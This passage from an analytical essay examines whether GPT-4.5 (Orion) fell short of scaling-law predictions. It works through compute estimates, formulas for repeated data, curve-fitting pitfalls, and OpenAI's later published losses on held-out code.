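The other half of premise 3, that the increase was not a hundredfold, is much better supported. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. He estimates that an H100 is about three times as powerful as an A100, so using a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have taken about 800,000 H100s running for months. That is more chips than OpenAI had, and it was also using its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

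The estimate of about ten times GPT-4's compute doesn't fit the other models well, however. Grok 3 used about twenty times GPT-4's compute, and Behemoth used only two and a half times. For an increase as small as Behemoth's, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts less than half the fall in loss that a tenfold increase would bring. There is no usable estimate for the other two models in Bloomberg's report, Claude 3.5 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI's list doesn't include the first and gives no compute figure for the second. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for Orion but untested for these two models.

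### Half a version number

OpenAI's version numbers made a tenfold increase in compute look small. In the conversation Lockwood excerpts, an employee says the company "kind of used the convention" of a hundredfold increase for each major number. Altman put it more strongly in a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025, saying that each number had been very close to a hundredfold increase. The estimated increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 67-fold, which roughly fits the convention.

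Under OpenAI's naming convention, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.5 to the version number. On that logarithmic scale, a model with thirteen times GPT-4's compute would be GPT-4.56, and the range of six to twenty-seven times runs from about GPT-4.4 to GPT-4.7. The name GPT-4.5 was therefore accurate by that convention.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have known this in November 2024, when the model was still called Orion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI had probably intended Orion to be GPT-5. If so, people who expected a whole step were right about the plan, and OpenAI chose the more modest name later. The Information's sources compared Orion with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had taken an increase in compute about five times as large.

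This defence works less well against Bloomberg's report, whose sources doubted that Orion was as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 also followed the convention, that earlier step was half a step too, and the comparison was fair. A defender of the laws can still reply that equal multiples of compute bring smaller and smaller falls in loss, but this reply depends on premise 2, not on version numbers.

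### Two years of better methods

The comparison so far has used raw compute, the number of operations the chips performed. Laboratories also learn to get more from each operation through better model designs, training procedures and data. Effective compute multiplies raw compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A model trained with ten times as many operations as GPT-4, and three times as efficiently, has thirty times GPT-4's effective compute.

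GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4. tmychow assumes that efficiency improves fourfold each year, or sixteenfold over two years. Toby Ord's figure of about threefold a year gives about ninefold. With a tenfold increase in raw compute as well, GPT-4.5 would have had between 90 and 160 times GPT-4's effective compute, which is about the increase for a whole version number.

Counting effective compute makes the scaling laws harder to defend, because they then predict a larger improvement. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times GPT-4's compute should lower the loss by 0.028, while 90 to 160 times the effective compute should lower it by 0.046 to 0.050. A base model whose loss fell by only 0.028 would match the formula for raw compute but still be a poor result, because it would mean either that two years of research had added nothing or that scaling had helped less than forecast. Defenders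 can't use the half step in raw compute to explain why the gains were small and then count gains from better methods as proof that scaling worked.

0.046 may be too demanding. Some of the progress in those two years came from post-training, which doesn't lower a base model's loss. Some methods that look good in small experiments also fail in large ones. According to Timewell, OpenAI spent the year before the run testing for this, adding new techniques to GPT-4's design one at a time in large trial runs to see which still helped as the scale grew. A technique that arrived late or failed a trial would have contributed nothing to GPT-4.5.

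Even so, one year of progress at Ord's rate would raise the predicted fall to 0.038, a third more than the figure for raw compute alone. The fairest test would compare GPT-4.5 with smaller models that OpenAI had trained by the same methods, which only OpenAI could do in 2024.

### The step that users saw

By early 2025, most people had moved from the original GPT-4 to newer models. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator who tracks the chips available for training, argues that some of these had already used more compute than GPT-4. He estimates that the latest generation used only three to five times as much compute as the models people compared it with. The results of one such small step don't show that several would achieve little. Nesov thinks training compute could grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and a fivefold increase is only about a fifth of that on a logarithmic scale.

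He is right that compute had already grown. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-4. That estimate is fairly reliable because it is based on the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. A smaller model can also use more compute than a larger one if its developer trains it on much more text. So GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, could have used more compute than GPT-4, even though tmychow puts models of its generation at a quarter to an eighth of GPT-4's size.

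Nesov's multiple is probably somewhat too low. Nesov assumes that developers fully used their 2023 clusters of around 30,000 H100s, which would put GPT-4o near 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used only 1 to 5 × 10²⁵. If GPT-4.5 used 2.7 × 10²⁶, that is at least five times as much as GPT-4o and about seven times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

Extra compute was also not the main reason the newer models were hard to beat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's loss figures from November 2026 as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, with GPT-4.5 an exception. A change of tokenizer may distort the comparison, but if the comparison holds, GPT-4o owed most of its advantage over GPT-4 to post-training. GPT-4.5 could then have had a tenfold lead in pretraining compute and still have seemed only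 a little better than the model people were already using.

### What people had been led to expect

The more exact forecasts made before November 2024 were about inputs. An October 2024 copy of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reported that training compute was growing fourfold a year, and correctly predicted that the largest models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 or 2025. In the same year, Epoch AI calculated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data centre campuses then under discussion could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The lower figure is 500 times GPT-4's training compute. Both forecasts extend trends in spending and construction. They do not use a scaling law or predict what the resulting models would be able to do.

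Statements about ability were much vaguer. On 2 May 2024, according to a timeline kept by Alan D. Thompson, Altman said the most important thing about GPT-5 compared with GPT-4 was "just that it'll be smarter". That month he also told staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than its predecessor. Scaling laws support the first statement if lower loss makes a model smarter. They don't support the second, because they don't specify how far loss must fall for a model to count as "significantly better". Nor do they support OpenAI's internal goal of a model "10x smarter", because they don't measure smartness.

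For many people, the expectation seems to have come from GPT-4 itself. In a demonstration at its launch, it turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working website, and tmychow recalls that such feats had seemed unimaginable with GPT-3.5. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, writes that GPT-4's success strengthened belief in "scaling laws", by which he means the idea that a dramatically larger model will be much more capable. But the formulas that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams published predict only a lower loss, not greater capability.

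The Chinchilla formula predicted a smaller fall in loss after GPT-4 than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because the loss remaining above the formula's floor at GPT-4's compute was already less than that earlier fall. A second leap in ability like GPT-4's was still possible, but only if a given fall in loss had begun to bring a larger gain in ability, and the formula gives no reason to expect that.

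The expected timing was unrealistic too. According to Epoch AI, many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, only eight months after GPT-4 came out. You told Transformer that a hundredfold increase in compute every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but would still require nearly fivefold annual growth. A GPT-5 released in 2023 or 2024 therefore could not have used a hundred times as much compute as GPT-4.

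Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, blamed the laboratories for leading people to expect more than the scaling laws predicted. He wrote in November 2024 that scaling still worked and that OpenAI and its rivals had "oversold their promises". He thought OpenAI had raised expectations it would struggle to meet by talking about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, as imminent. Users took this to mean a far better ChatGPT, whereas Lambert believed OpenAI was building a larger system in which GPT-5 would be only one part.

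Lambert also gave a reason why a better model might not impress people. GPT-3.5 made chat compelling but unreliable, and GPT-4 made everyday chat, coding and mathematics practical. He could not say what a better chat model would add. Because these models sound clever, people already assume they can do a wide range of things. Much of the improvement therefore goes into making them do those things reliably, and he wrote that robustness "is hard to get excited about."

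Lambert's only evidence that scaling still worked was that he had heard nothing to the contrary from inside the laboratories. His charge of overselling is easier to support, although he quotes no particular promise. Altman's remark to his staff in May is one example, and OpenAI kept making such claims after the disappointment. When it launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities", which is a promise about ability that a formula for loss cannot support.

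## What would count as a departure from the power law

The power law predicts loss, so only a measurement of loss can contradict it. If OpenAI had published Orion's loss in November 2024 and it had been higher than people expected, a change in the power law would have been only one of at least five possible explanations.

The best way to identify a departure is to plot the reducible loss, *L* − *E*, against compute, *C*, with both axes logarithmic. If *L* = *E* + *AC*^(−α), the points lie on a straight line with slope −α. In the strict sense, a departure is a lasting change to a shallower slope among models trained with the same methods and text, and evaluated on the same test, as the models used to fit the line.

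| What happened | Mark on a plot of loss against compute |
|---|---|
| The exponent became smaller beyond some scale | The reducible loss follows one straight line, then a shallower one, and later models stay on the shallower line |
| The loss came close to the irreducible loss | The total loss flattens, but the reducible loss stays on its line |
| Fresh text ran short | Points rise off the line gradually, from the scale at which the unique text ran out, and may eventually turn upward |
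| A training run went wrong | One point lies above the line, and a repaired run returns to it |
| The training text, test text or tokenizer changed | The points jump, up or down, and begin a new line |

### A smaller exponent

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, provide a formula for a curve whose slope changes. With a single break it is

$$L(C) = a + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{C}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

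Here *a* is the floor, *b* sets the height of the curve, *d* is the compute at which the break occurs, and *f* controls how gradual the break is. When *C* is far below *d*, the large bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent *c*₀. When *C* is far above *d*, the exponent becomes *c*₀ + *c*₁. A negative *c*₁ therefore means that extra compute helps less after the break.

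Even a severe break would be hard to see at first. Suppose the exponent of the refitted Chinchilla formula halved from 0.178 to 0.089 at GPT-4's compute. A model with ten times that compute would then have a loss of 1.885 instead of 1.873. The difference of 0.012 is less than half the error from rounding the constants of the original Chinchilla formula.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones and found that it extrapolated best on 75 percent of the language tasks they tried. But each break adds three constants, and they acknowledge that a curve with enough segments can fit any smooth function. In most of their tests, the points used for fitting already surrounded a break, so the results don't show that anyone could predict a break before it began.

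A bend in the loss curve also doesn't have to mean that something failed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits its training runs with two power-law terms above a shared floor. The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly, so it makes up a growing share of the reducible loss as compute increases, and the curve becomes shallower. Someone who had adopted that formula in advance would have expected the slowdown.

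One theory predicts where gains from size should end. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on a model's width, the number of dimensions it uses internally to represent a token. Models squeeze tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere with each other. Doubling the width roughly halves the resulting error. Once the width equals the vocabulary size, the overlap is gone and extra width brings no further gain from this source. Based on these rough figures, a model would have to become about ten times wider to reach that point. Ten times the compute allows about three times the parameters, which makes a model of constant depth only 1.8 times wider.

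### The floor, faulty runs and changed text

A formula with a floor already predicts that the total loss will flatten, and subtracting the floor makes the line on a log-log plot straight again. Useful progress can also continue near the floor. A comment on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post, cites experiments in which generative models approaching their floor kept getting better at classification when fine-tuned for it.

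Faulty runs are harder to recognise, because a straight line appears only while several parts of the training setup work together. The training objective has to keep rewarding better prediction, however good the model already is. The text has to contain patterns rare enough that the model hasn't learned them yet but common enough that it can. The architecture has to be able to represent those patterns and stay numerically stable as it grows. The optimiser has to keep lowering the loss, and the infrastructure has to run training correctly across many chips.

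All of this gets harder as models grow, so a fault can stay hidden in small experiments. For example, a bug might leak a trace of the token the model is supposed to predict. A small model may be unable to use the leak, while a large one learns to rely on it and then predicts badly when the leak is absent. Until someone found the bug, the plot would appear to show a break at a particular scale.

A fault in the data can have the same effect. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* reports that repeating 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million, even though the other 90 percent of the training tokens were unique. Someone who saw only the final loss might have concluded that doubling the model's size had not helped.

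Changing the text or the tokenizer can move the loss by more than scaling does. For example, a model with a loss of 1.90 per token, whose tokens average 4 bytes of text, needs 1.90 / (4 ln 2) = 0.69 bits per byte. If a new model predicts the same text equally well but uses tokens that are 10 percent longer, it still needs 0.69 bits per byte, but its loss per token rises to 2.09 because each token covers more text. That increase of 0.19 is nearly seven times the fall that the refit predicts for ten times GPT-4's compute.

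Bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of test text. The fitted floors for Wikipedia and Cosmopedia differ by about half a unit, so moving a test from one towards the other could hide a failed run or make a successful one look like a failure. Laboratories also change what they train on, often by adding mathematics and code. A model trained on a new mixture may follow a different scaling line even on an unchanged test. That difference between the two recipes would not show whether either had stopped scaling.

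### When compute grows tenfold and the text does not

The shortage that The Information's sources described is the most plausible of these explanations for Orion, and it has a formula. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some of which went through the same text hundreds of times. They assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the repetitions, with an approximation for the sum, gives

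$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* the number of times the model repeats them after the first pass. *D*′ is the effective amount of data, the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. The constant *R*\* was estimated at about 15.4. After a few repetitions *D*′ is almost as large as the total number of tokens processed, but it can never exceed 16.4 times *U*.

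The same team treated parameters in the same way, because a very large model cannot learn more from a small text than the text contains. If *U*_N is the best model size for the unique text, and the actual model is larger by *R*_N times that size, the effective number of parameters is

$$N' = U_N + U_N R_N^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R_N/R_N^{*}}\right)$$

with *R*_N\* at about 5.3. To predict the loss, *N*′ and *D*′ replace *N* and *D* in the Chinchilla formula.

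With this team's constants, the best model for GPT-4's estimated compute has 412 billion parameters, 8.1 trillion training tokens and a loss of 1.953. Now let compute grow tenfold while the supply of text stays at 8.1 trillion tokens. The usual split calls for 1.30 trillion parameters and 25.6 trillion tokens, so the model must go through the text 3.16 times, which is 2.16 repetitions. Then

$$D' = 8.1 \times \left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-2.16/15.4}\right)\right] \approx 24.4\ \text{trillion}$$

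and *N*′ is 1.14 trillion. The data penalty is 0.028, the size penalty 0.029 and the predicted loss 1.927. With fresh text it would have been 1.925. The table continues the calculation with the same split between parameters and tokens.

| Compute, as a multiple of GPT-4's | Passes through the text | Loss with fresh text | Loss with the same 8.1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.953 | 1.953 |
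| 10 | 3.2 | 1.925 | 1.927 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.906 | 1.912 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.894 | 1.907 |

A tenfold increase in compute therefore keeps 94 percent of its benefit even with no new tokens. The shortage of text becomes serious only at larger increases. Under this formula, no amount of compute could bring the loss from training on those 8.1 trillion tokens below about 1.907. With fresh text, a hundred times GPT-4's compute would reach roughly the same loss.

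Newer experiments make repetition look more costly. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run in their main set with a run of the same size and length on fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte, followed

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(\text{passes} - 1)\,N}{U}$$

In the worked example, *z* is 0.35. At 4 bytes per token, the extra loss would be about 0.018 per token. That is ten times what the 2023 formula gives and about two-thirds of the benefit of the tenfold increase.

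That figure is probably too high for a large model. The biggest model in Chai and Xiong's main set had 361 million parameters, and the one in the example is 3,600 times larger. Muennighoff's team trained a model between those sizes, with 8.7 billion parameters, and its loss after four passes was only 0.5 percent higher than after one pass through four times as much text. Chai and Xiong's relation would give about 1.5 percent, although the two teams used different text and training methods. The relation also conflicts with another of their results at the size of the example. They find that repeated tokens keep at least half the value of fresh ones up to about 2.7(*D*/*N*)^0.24 passes, almost regardless of model size. That limit is 5.5 passes here, yet an extra loss of 0.018 would leave the model worse than if training had stopped after one pass.

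There is also a theoretical reason to expect repetition to do less harm. The 2023 formula assumes that the value of repeating text doesn't depend on how much text there is. In lecture slides, Lyu (2026) questions this assumption and presents an analysis of linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, in which larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times.

The 2023 formula clearly fails when repetition does harm, because it allows repeated text to become worthless but never to raise the loss. Of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass through the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass. With half a billion unique tokens, their fitted curves reach the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and any further compute raises it. The order of the text also matters, since replaying blocks of it consecutively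 raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte even though the token counts were identical.

None of these formulas covers synthetic text, which OpenAI reportedly used to make up the shortage. The worked example also doesn't cover a shortage of one kind of text, such as the code that Bloomberg's sources mentioned. A model can have plenty of text overall but too little of the kind that matters for a particular job.

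### Whether a shortage of text refutes the law

On one view, running out of new text does not count as a departure from the power law. The data term of the Chinchilla formula counts new tokens, so the version with compute alone follows only if a laboratory can get as much new text as the best split of compute between model size and data requires. When new text runs out, the compute-only version gives the wrong loss, but the full formula is still correct for the text that was available. Muennighoff's version reduces to the Chinchilla formula when no data is repeated, so it extends the law to repeated data without contradicting it.

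The other answer is that the law that mattered was the one based on compute alone. Companies were deciding whether to buy ten times as many chips, and they wanted the lower loss that this law predicted. If they can no longer get enough fresh text, a law that holds only when they can is a poor guide to the next model. Its defenders could also explain away any bad result by adding another term to the formula.

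This last objection is fair against corrections devised after a disappointing result. It is much weaker against *R*\*, which Muennighoff's team published in 2023, before Orion's training run. If Orion had fallen short by the amount their formula gives, the formula would have predicted it correctly. But in the worked example that amount is only 0.002. If Orion's loss had been 0.02 too high, running out of data would not have been enough to explain it, unless the text was of the wrong kind or Chai and Xiong's higher penalty applies to very large models. When text runs short, the simple law does fail to describe what additional compute will achieve, but the relation between loss, parameters and fresh data still holds.

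### How a fit can create or hide a bend

All of these distinctions depend on knowing where the power-law line was. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), a review, has a section on why scaling laws are tricky to fit in practice. The loss floor, *E*, is enough to cause trouble on its own, because plotting the reducible loss requires first choosing a value for *E*.

If losses followed the refitted Chinchilla formula exactly from 2 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the true exponent would be 0.178 throughout. An analyst who set the loss floor too low by 0.03, which is one standard error in the refit, would see the exponent drop from 0.17 over the first tenfold increase in compute to 0.12 over the last, as if scaling were slowing down. Setting the floor too high by the same amount would make the exponent appear to rise from 0.19 to 0.32, as if scaling were speeding up.

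The same freedom can hide a real break. Suppose again that the exponent halves at GPT-4's compute, but that we have only three models, trained with 0.1, 1 and 10 times that compute. An ordinary power law with a floor of 1.876 and an exponent of 0.44 passes exactly through all three losses. Both constants are badly wrong, but we could discover that only by testing smaller models.

The choice of runs and the fitting method matter too. Muennighoff's team removed runs in which too many parameters or repetitions had made the loss worse, because their formula could not represent such runs. This was reasonable for estimating *R*\*, but it means the fitted curve cannot show the loss turning upward. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of finding the best model size, in which researchers train models of several sizes with equal compute and fit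 a parabola to their losses. The method gave biased answers even on artificial data without noise. For Meta's Llama 3, the resulting error in model size was equivalent to wasting 6.5 percent of the training compute. On the refit, that would raise the loss by only about 0.001, which is too little to produce a noticeable bend by itself.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, warns that the choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting procedure can each change a study's conclusions. Most methods return a single best curve, although *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that extrapolations from such curves are inherently uncertain. One new model therefore rarely shows whether results have departed from the power law. A point slightly above the curve could be the start of a shallower line,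 the result of a bad training run or a sign that the curve's estimated loss floor was a little too low. A break adds three constants to the formula, which one point cannot determine.

### A test for a real departure

A laboratory could separate a departure from a mistaken expectation in four steps.

1. Before the large run ends, fit a curve to smaller models that share its methods and mixture of text, and record the predicted loss with a margin of error.
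2. Test all the models on the same text, which none of them saw in training, and express the results in bits per byte.
3. Count the unique tokens and correct for repetition, using constants fixed before the run.
4. If the loss is still above the margin, look for faults and train at least two more models near or beyond the suspected break. After a faulty run, new models should return to the old line. If the exponent has changed, they should lie together on a shallower one.

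If the loss falls within the margin and users are still disappointed, the expectation was wrong. The margin has to be narrow, because detecting even a halving of the exponent after a tenfold increase in compute requires predicting the total loss to within about 0.6 percent.

The test requires the parameter count, total and unique tokens, compute and final loss of every model in the series. It also requires a few repeated small runs to measure how much the loss varies by chance.

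## What the measured losses show

Premise 4 is that the disappointing models' loss fell as the scaling laws predicted. Testing it requires a prediction and a measurement of the same model's loss. OpenAI published both for GPT-4. For GPT-4.5, it published only the measurement, 21 months after the model's release, so outsiders have to work out the predicted loss themselves.

### The forecast for GPT-4

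OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training text, and fitted a power law with a floor to the results. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reported that the final loss matched it closely.

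This extrapolation covers four powers of ten in compute, while the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 covers about one. But the loss curve is shallow near its floor, so even a large error in the exponent changes the loss only a little. OpenAI gave no margin of error, so "closely" could mean an accuracy better or worse than the 0.6 percent needed to detect a halved exponent after a tenfold increase in compute.

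OpenAI also withheld the model's size, training compute, hardware and data. Its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the report gives the form of the fitted equation without the constants, so nobody outside the company could extend the curve to the next model.

### What insiders said about GPT-4.5

In a recorded conversation that OpenAI released in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team told Altman that test loss was predictable. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the team preferred loss on held-out internal text, such as the company's monorepo (the single repository that holds its code), to scores on public benchmarks. Models trained on much of the internet have often already seen the benchmark questions or close variants of them.

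Hardware failed often early in GPT-4.5's training run, and a rare software bug caused crashes that the engineers at first blamed on several separate faults. They eventually traced the bug to a summation function in PyTorch, the software library they used. A somewhat high loss for GPT-4.5 could therefore have come from problems with the run rather than a change in the scaling law.

The team's testimony is some evidence, because its members knew the real numbers. But they were also defending a product that had a lukewarm reception, and they gave no figures for the predicted or final loss. Mark Chen's earlier claim of "the same returns" had the same weakness.

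Nathan Lambert's remark in November 2024 that the curves were "starting to bend slightly" is some evidence that losses were departing from the scaling laws. He was defending scaling at the time, which makes the remark more credible, but he had it second-hand and gave no data. He also left unclear which curves he meant. He wrote that more spending had straightened them, but on a plot of loss against compute, more spending only moves a model further along the curve. He may have meant progress over time.

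### The losses OpenAI published in 2026

Much better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the loss, or log-perplexity, of its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of an unreleased model. Pachocki, who wrote the post, wanted the industry to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. That gave OpenAI a reason to emphasise how fast its latest models were improving, but little reason to make GPT-4.5 look good.

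According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. OpenAI therefore used the same kind of text to forecast GPT-4's loss, judge GPT-4.5 and compare all its base models. The table gives the approximate values that OpenAI and Microsoft have stated, and places the other models by their relative positions on OpenAI's chart.

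| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's held-out code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 | Below GPT-4, close to GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Close to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Roughly 0.82 |
| The model whose answers to open mathematics problems Pachocki calls groundbreaking | About 0.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Far below GPT-5.2 |
| Unreleased model | Below GPT-6.2 Astra |

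GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, yet their base models predict this code about equally well. GPT-4.5, released between them, did better than GPT-5.2 and about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026.

GPT-4.5 stands out on the chart, and it was also trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-5 used less. A larger model made with older methods thus had a lower loss than a newer model, which would be strange if extra compute had stopped lowering the loss.

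In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the chart as confirming that pretraining has kept improving. This is right about what pretraining could achieve, but it overstates the progress of the base models OpenAI released between 2023 and 2025. Apart from GPT-4.5, those models barely improved on this test.

But the strong reading of the 2024 reports requires only that the loss fell by less than the scaling law predicted, so the size of the fall matters too.

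### The exponent between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

Two models on the same power law are enough to calculate its exponent, provided that we know the floor. If *L*₁ is the loss of the smaller model, *L*₂ that of the larger one and *r* the ratio of their training compute, then

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)}{\ln r}$$

For example, suppose the floor is 0.60 and GPT-4.5's loss is 0.84. The reducible loss then falls from 0.31 to 0.24. With thirteen times the compute, the middle of the hardware estimate, the exponent is ln(0.31/0.24) / ln 13, or 0.100.

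Both assumed losses could be wrong. According to Mint's summary of his post, Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't know the floor either. But the floor has to be lower than any loss a model has reached on the same text, so it must be below 0.76. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, so he presumably thinks the floor is below 0.68.

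GPT-4.5's loss is below GPT-4's 0.91 and probably no lower than about 0.82, the approximate loss of GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower bound is likely because GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's base models were improving again by then.

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on OpenAI's own test is a better baseline for the exponent than the 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula, which describes a different laboratory's models and a different body of text. If that step followed OpenAI's naming convention, compute increased tenfold. The table uses the step to forecast GPT-4.5's loss, then gives the exponent that each of four possible losses would imply.

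| Floor *E* | Exponent, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Forecast loss for GPT-4.5 | Exponent if GPT-4.5 is at 0.82 | At 0.84 | At 0.86 | At 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.828 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 0.30 | 0.054 | 0.832 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 | 0.077 | 0.836 | 0.097 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.840 | 0.134 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.844 | 0.183 | 0.134 | 0.091 | 0.052 |

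Most of the exponents for GPT-4.5 are well below 0.178. This is only weak evidence against premise 4, because the exponent for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is also below 0.178, whatever the floor, and few people thought GPT-4 was a sign that scaling had failed. A more likely explanation is that loss on OpenAI's code falls with a smaller exponent than loss did in the Chinchilla experiments.

The 2020 formula does no better. It has no floor and an exponent of 0.050, so it predicts a loss of 0.80 after a thirteenfold increase in compute, which is below the likely range for GPT-4.5. But loss also fell less than the formula predicts between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the exponent was only 0.037 assuming a floor of zero, so if this counts as a failure of the scaling laws, it happened before Orion.

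The choice of floor changes the exponent a lot but barely changes the forecast loss. A higher floor leaves less loss to remove, but it also means the previous step removed a larger share of the loss above the floor. These two effects nearly cancel over another step of similar size. Even a floor of 0.75, just below the lowest loss in the table of models, would raise the forecast only to about 0.85.

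A severe break would therefore show up on this test. If the exponent had halved after GPT-4, GPT-4.5's loss would be about 0.87 instead of 0.83 or 0.84. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the corresponding difference was only 0.012.

The forecast for GPT-4.5's loss depends on uncertain compute estimates. With a floor of 0.60, the forecast is 0.86 if GPT-4.5 used six times GPT-4's compute and 0.82 if it used twenty-seven times. If OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with no more compute than GPT-3, then compute increased 67-fold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the forecast for GPT-4.5 rises to about 0.87. Rounding in the published losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could move the forecast by another 0.01 either way.

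A loss between 0.82 and 0.87 would thus fit an unbroken scaling law, and most of GPT-4.5's likely range falls within those bounds. A loss of 0.89 would be hard to reconcile with the law. The figures support premise 4 to the extent that GPT-4.5's loss clearly fell, probably by about as much as the earlier step suggested it would, but they can't rule out a moderate bend in the curve. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the losses of the smaller models it trained with the same methods and any forecast it made before the run ended.

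The forecast also changes how premise 2 applies here, because a "small" fall in loss is larger on the company's code than on the text behind the Chinchilla formula. A fall from 0.91 to 0.84 is nearly 8 percent, about five times the 1.5 percent that the refit gives for a tenfold increase. A later model reached 0.76, so at least 16 percent of GPT-4's loss on this code was reducible, compared with 4 percent in the refit's example. The fall to 0.84 would raise the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 0.40 to 0.43, which is still a modest change.

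### Dates, compute and better methods

OpenAI's chart plots losses against dates. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which is the relationship a scaling law describes. A steep line on a chart of dates could mean that compute grew quickly, that methods improved or that OpenAI waited longer between large runs. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so, but the pace of progress could have increased without any change in the exponent.

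According to a footnote reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the drop in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Without compute figures for each model, outsiders can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods, so the newest models provide little evidence about whether the power law held.

For GPT-4.5 there are at least outside estimates of compute. But it also benefited from up to two years of better methods, and calculating the exponent from raw compute attributes those gains to scale. Suppose its effective compute was 90 to 160 times GPT-4's, as the earlier estimates of efficiency progress imply. With a floor of 0.60 and a loss of 0.84, the exponent then drops from 0.100 to between 0.050 and 0.057.

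This objection is correct, but it applies to the earlier step too. GPT-4 used better methods than GPT-3.5, so a fair comparison would have to reduce both exponents. The objection would count against premise 4 only if methods had improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 make that plausible, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

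GPT-5.2 could help separate the effect of size from that of better methods if OpenAI published its training compute. If GPT-5.2 used about as much as GPT-4, nearly three years of research did little to reduce loss on this test, and almost all of GPT-4.5's gain came from its size. If it used much less, better methods made up for the missing compute and probably helped GPT-4.5 as well.

### Changes in the tokenizer and the test

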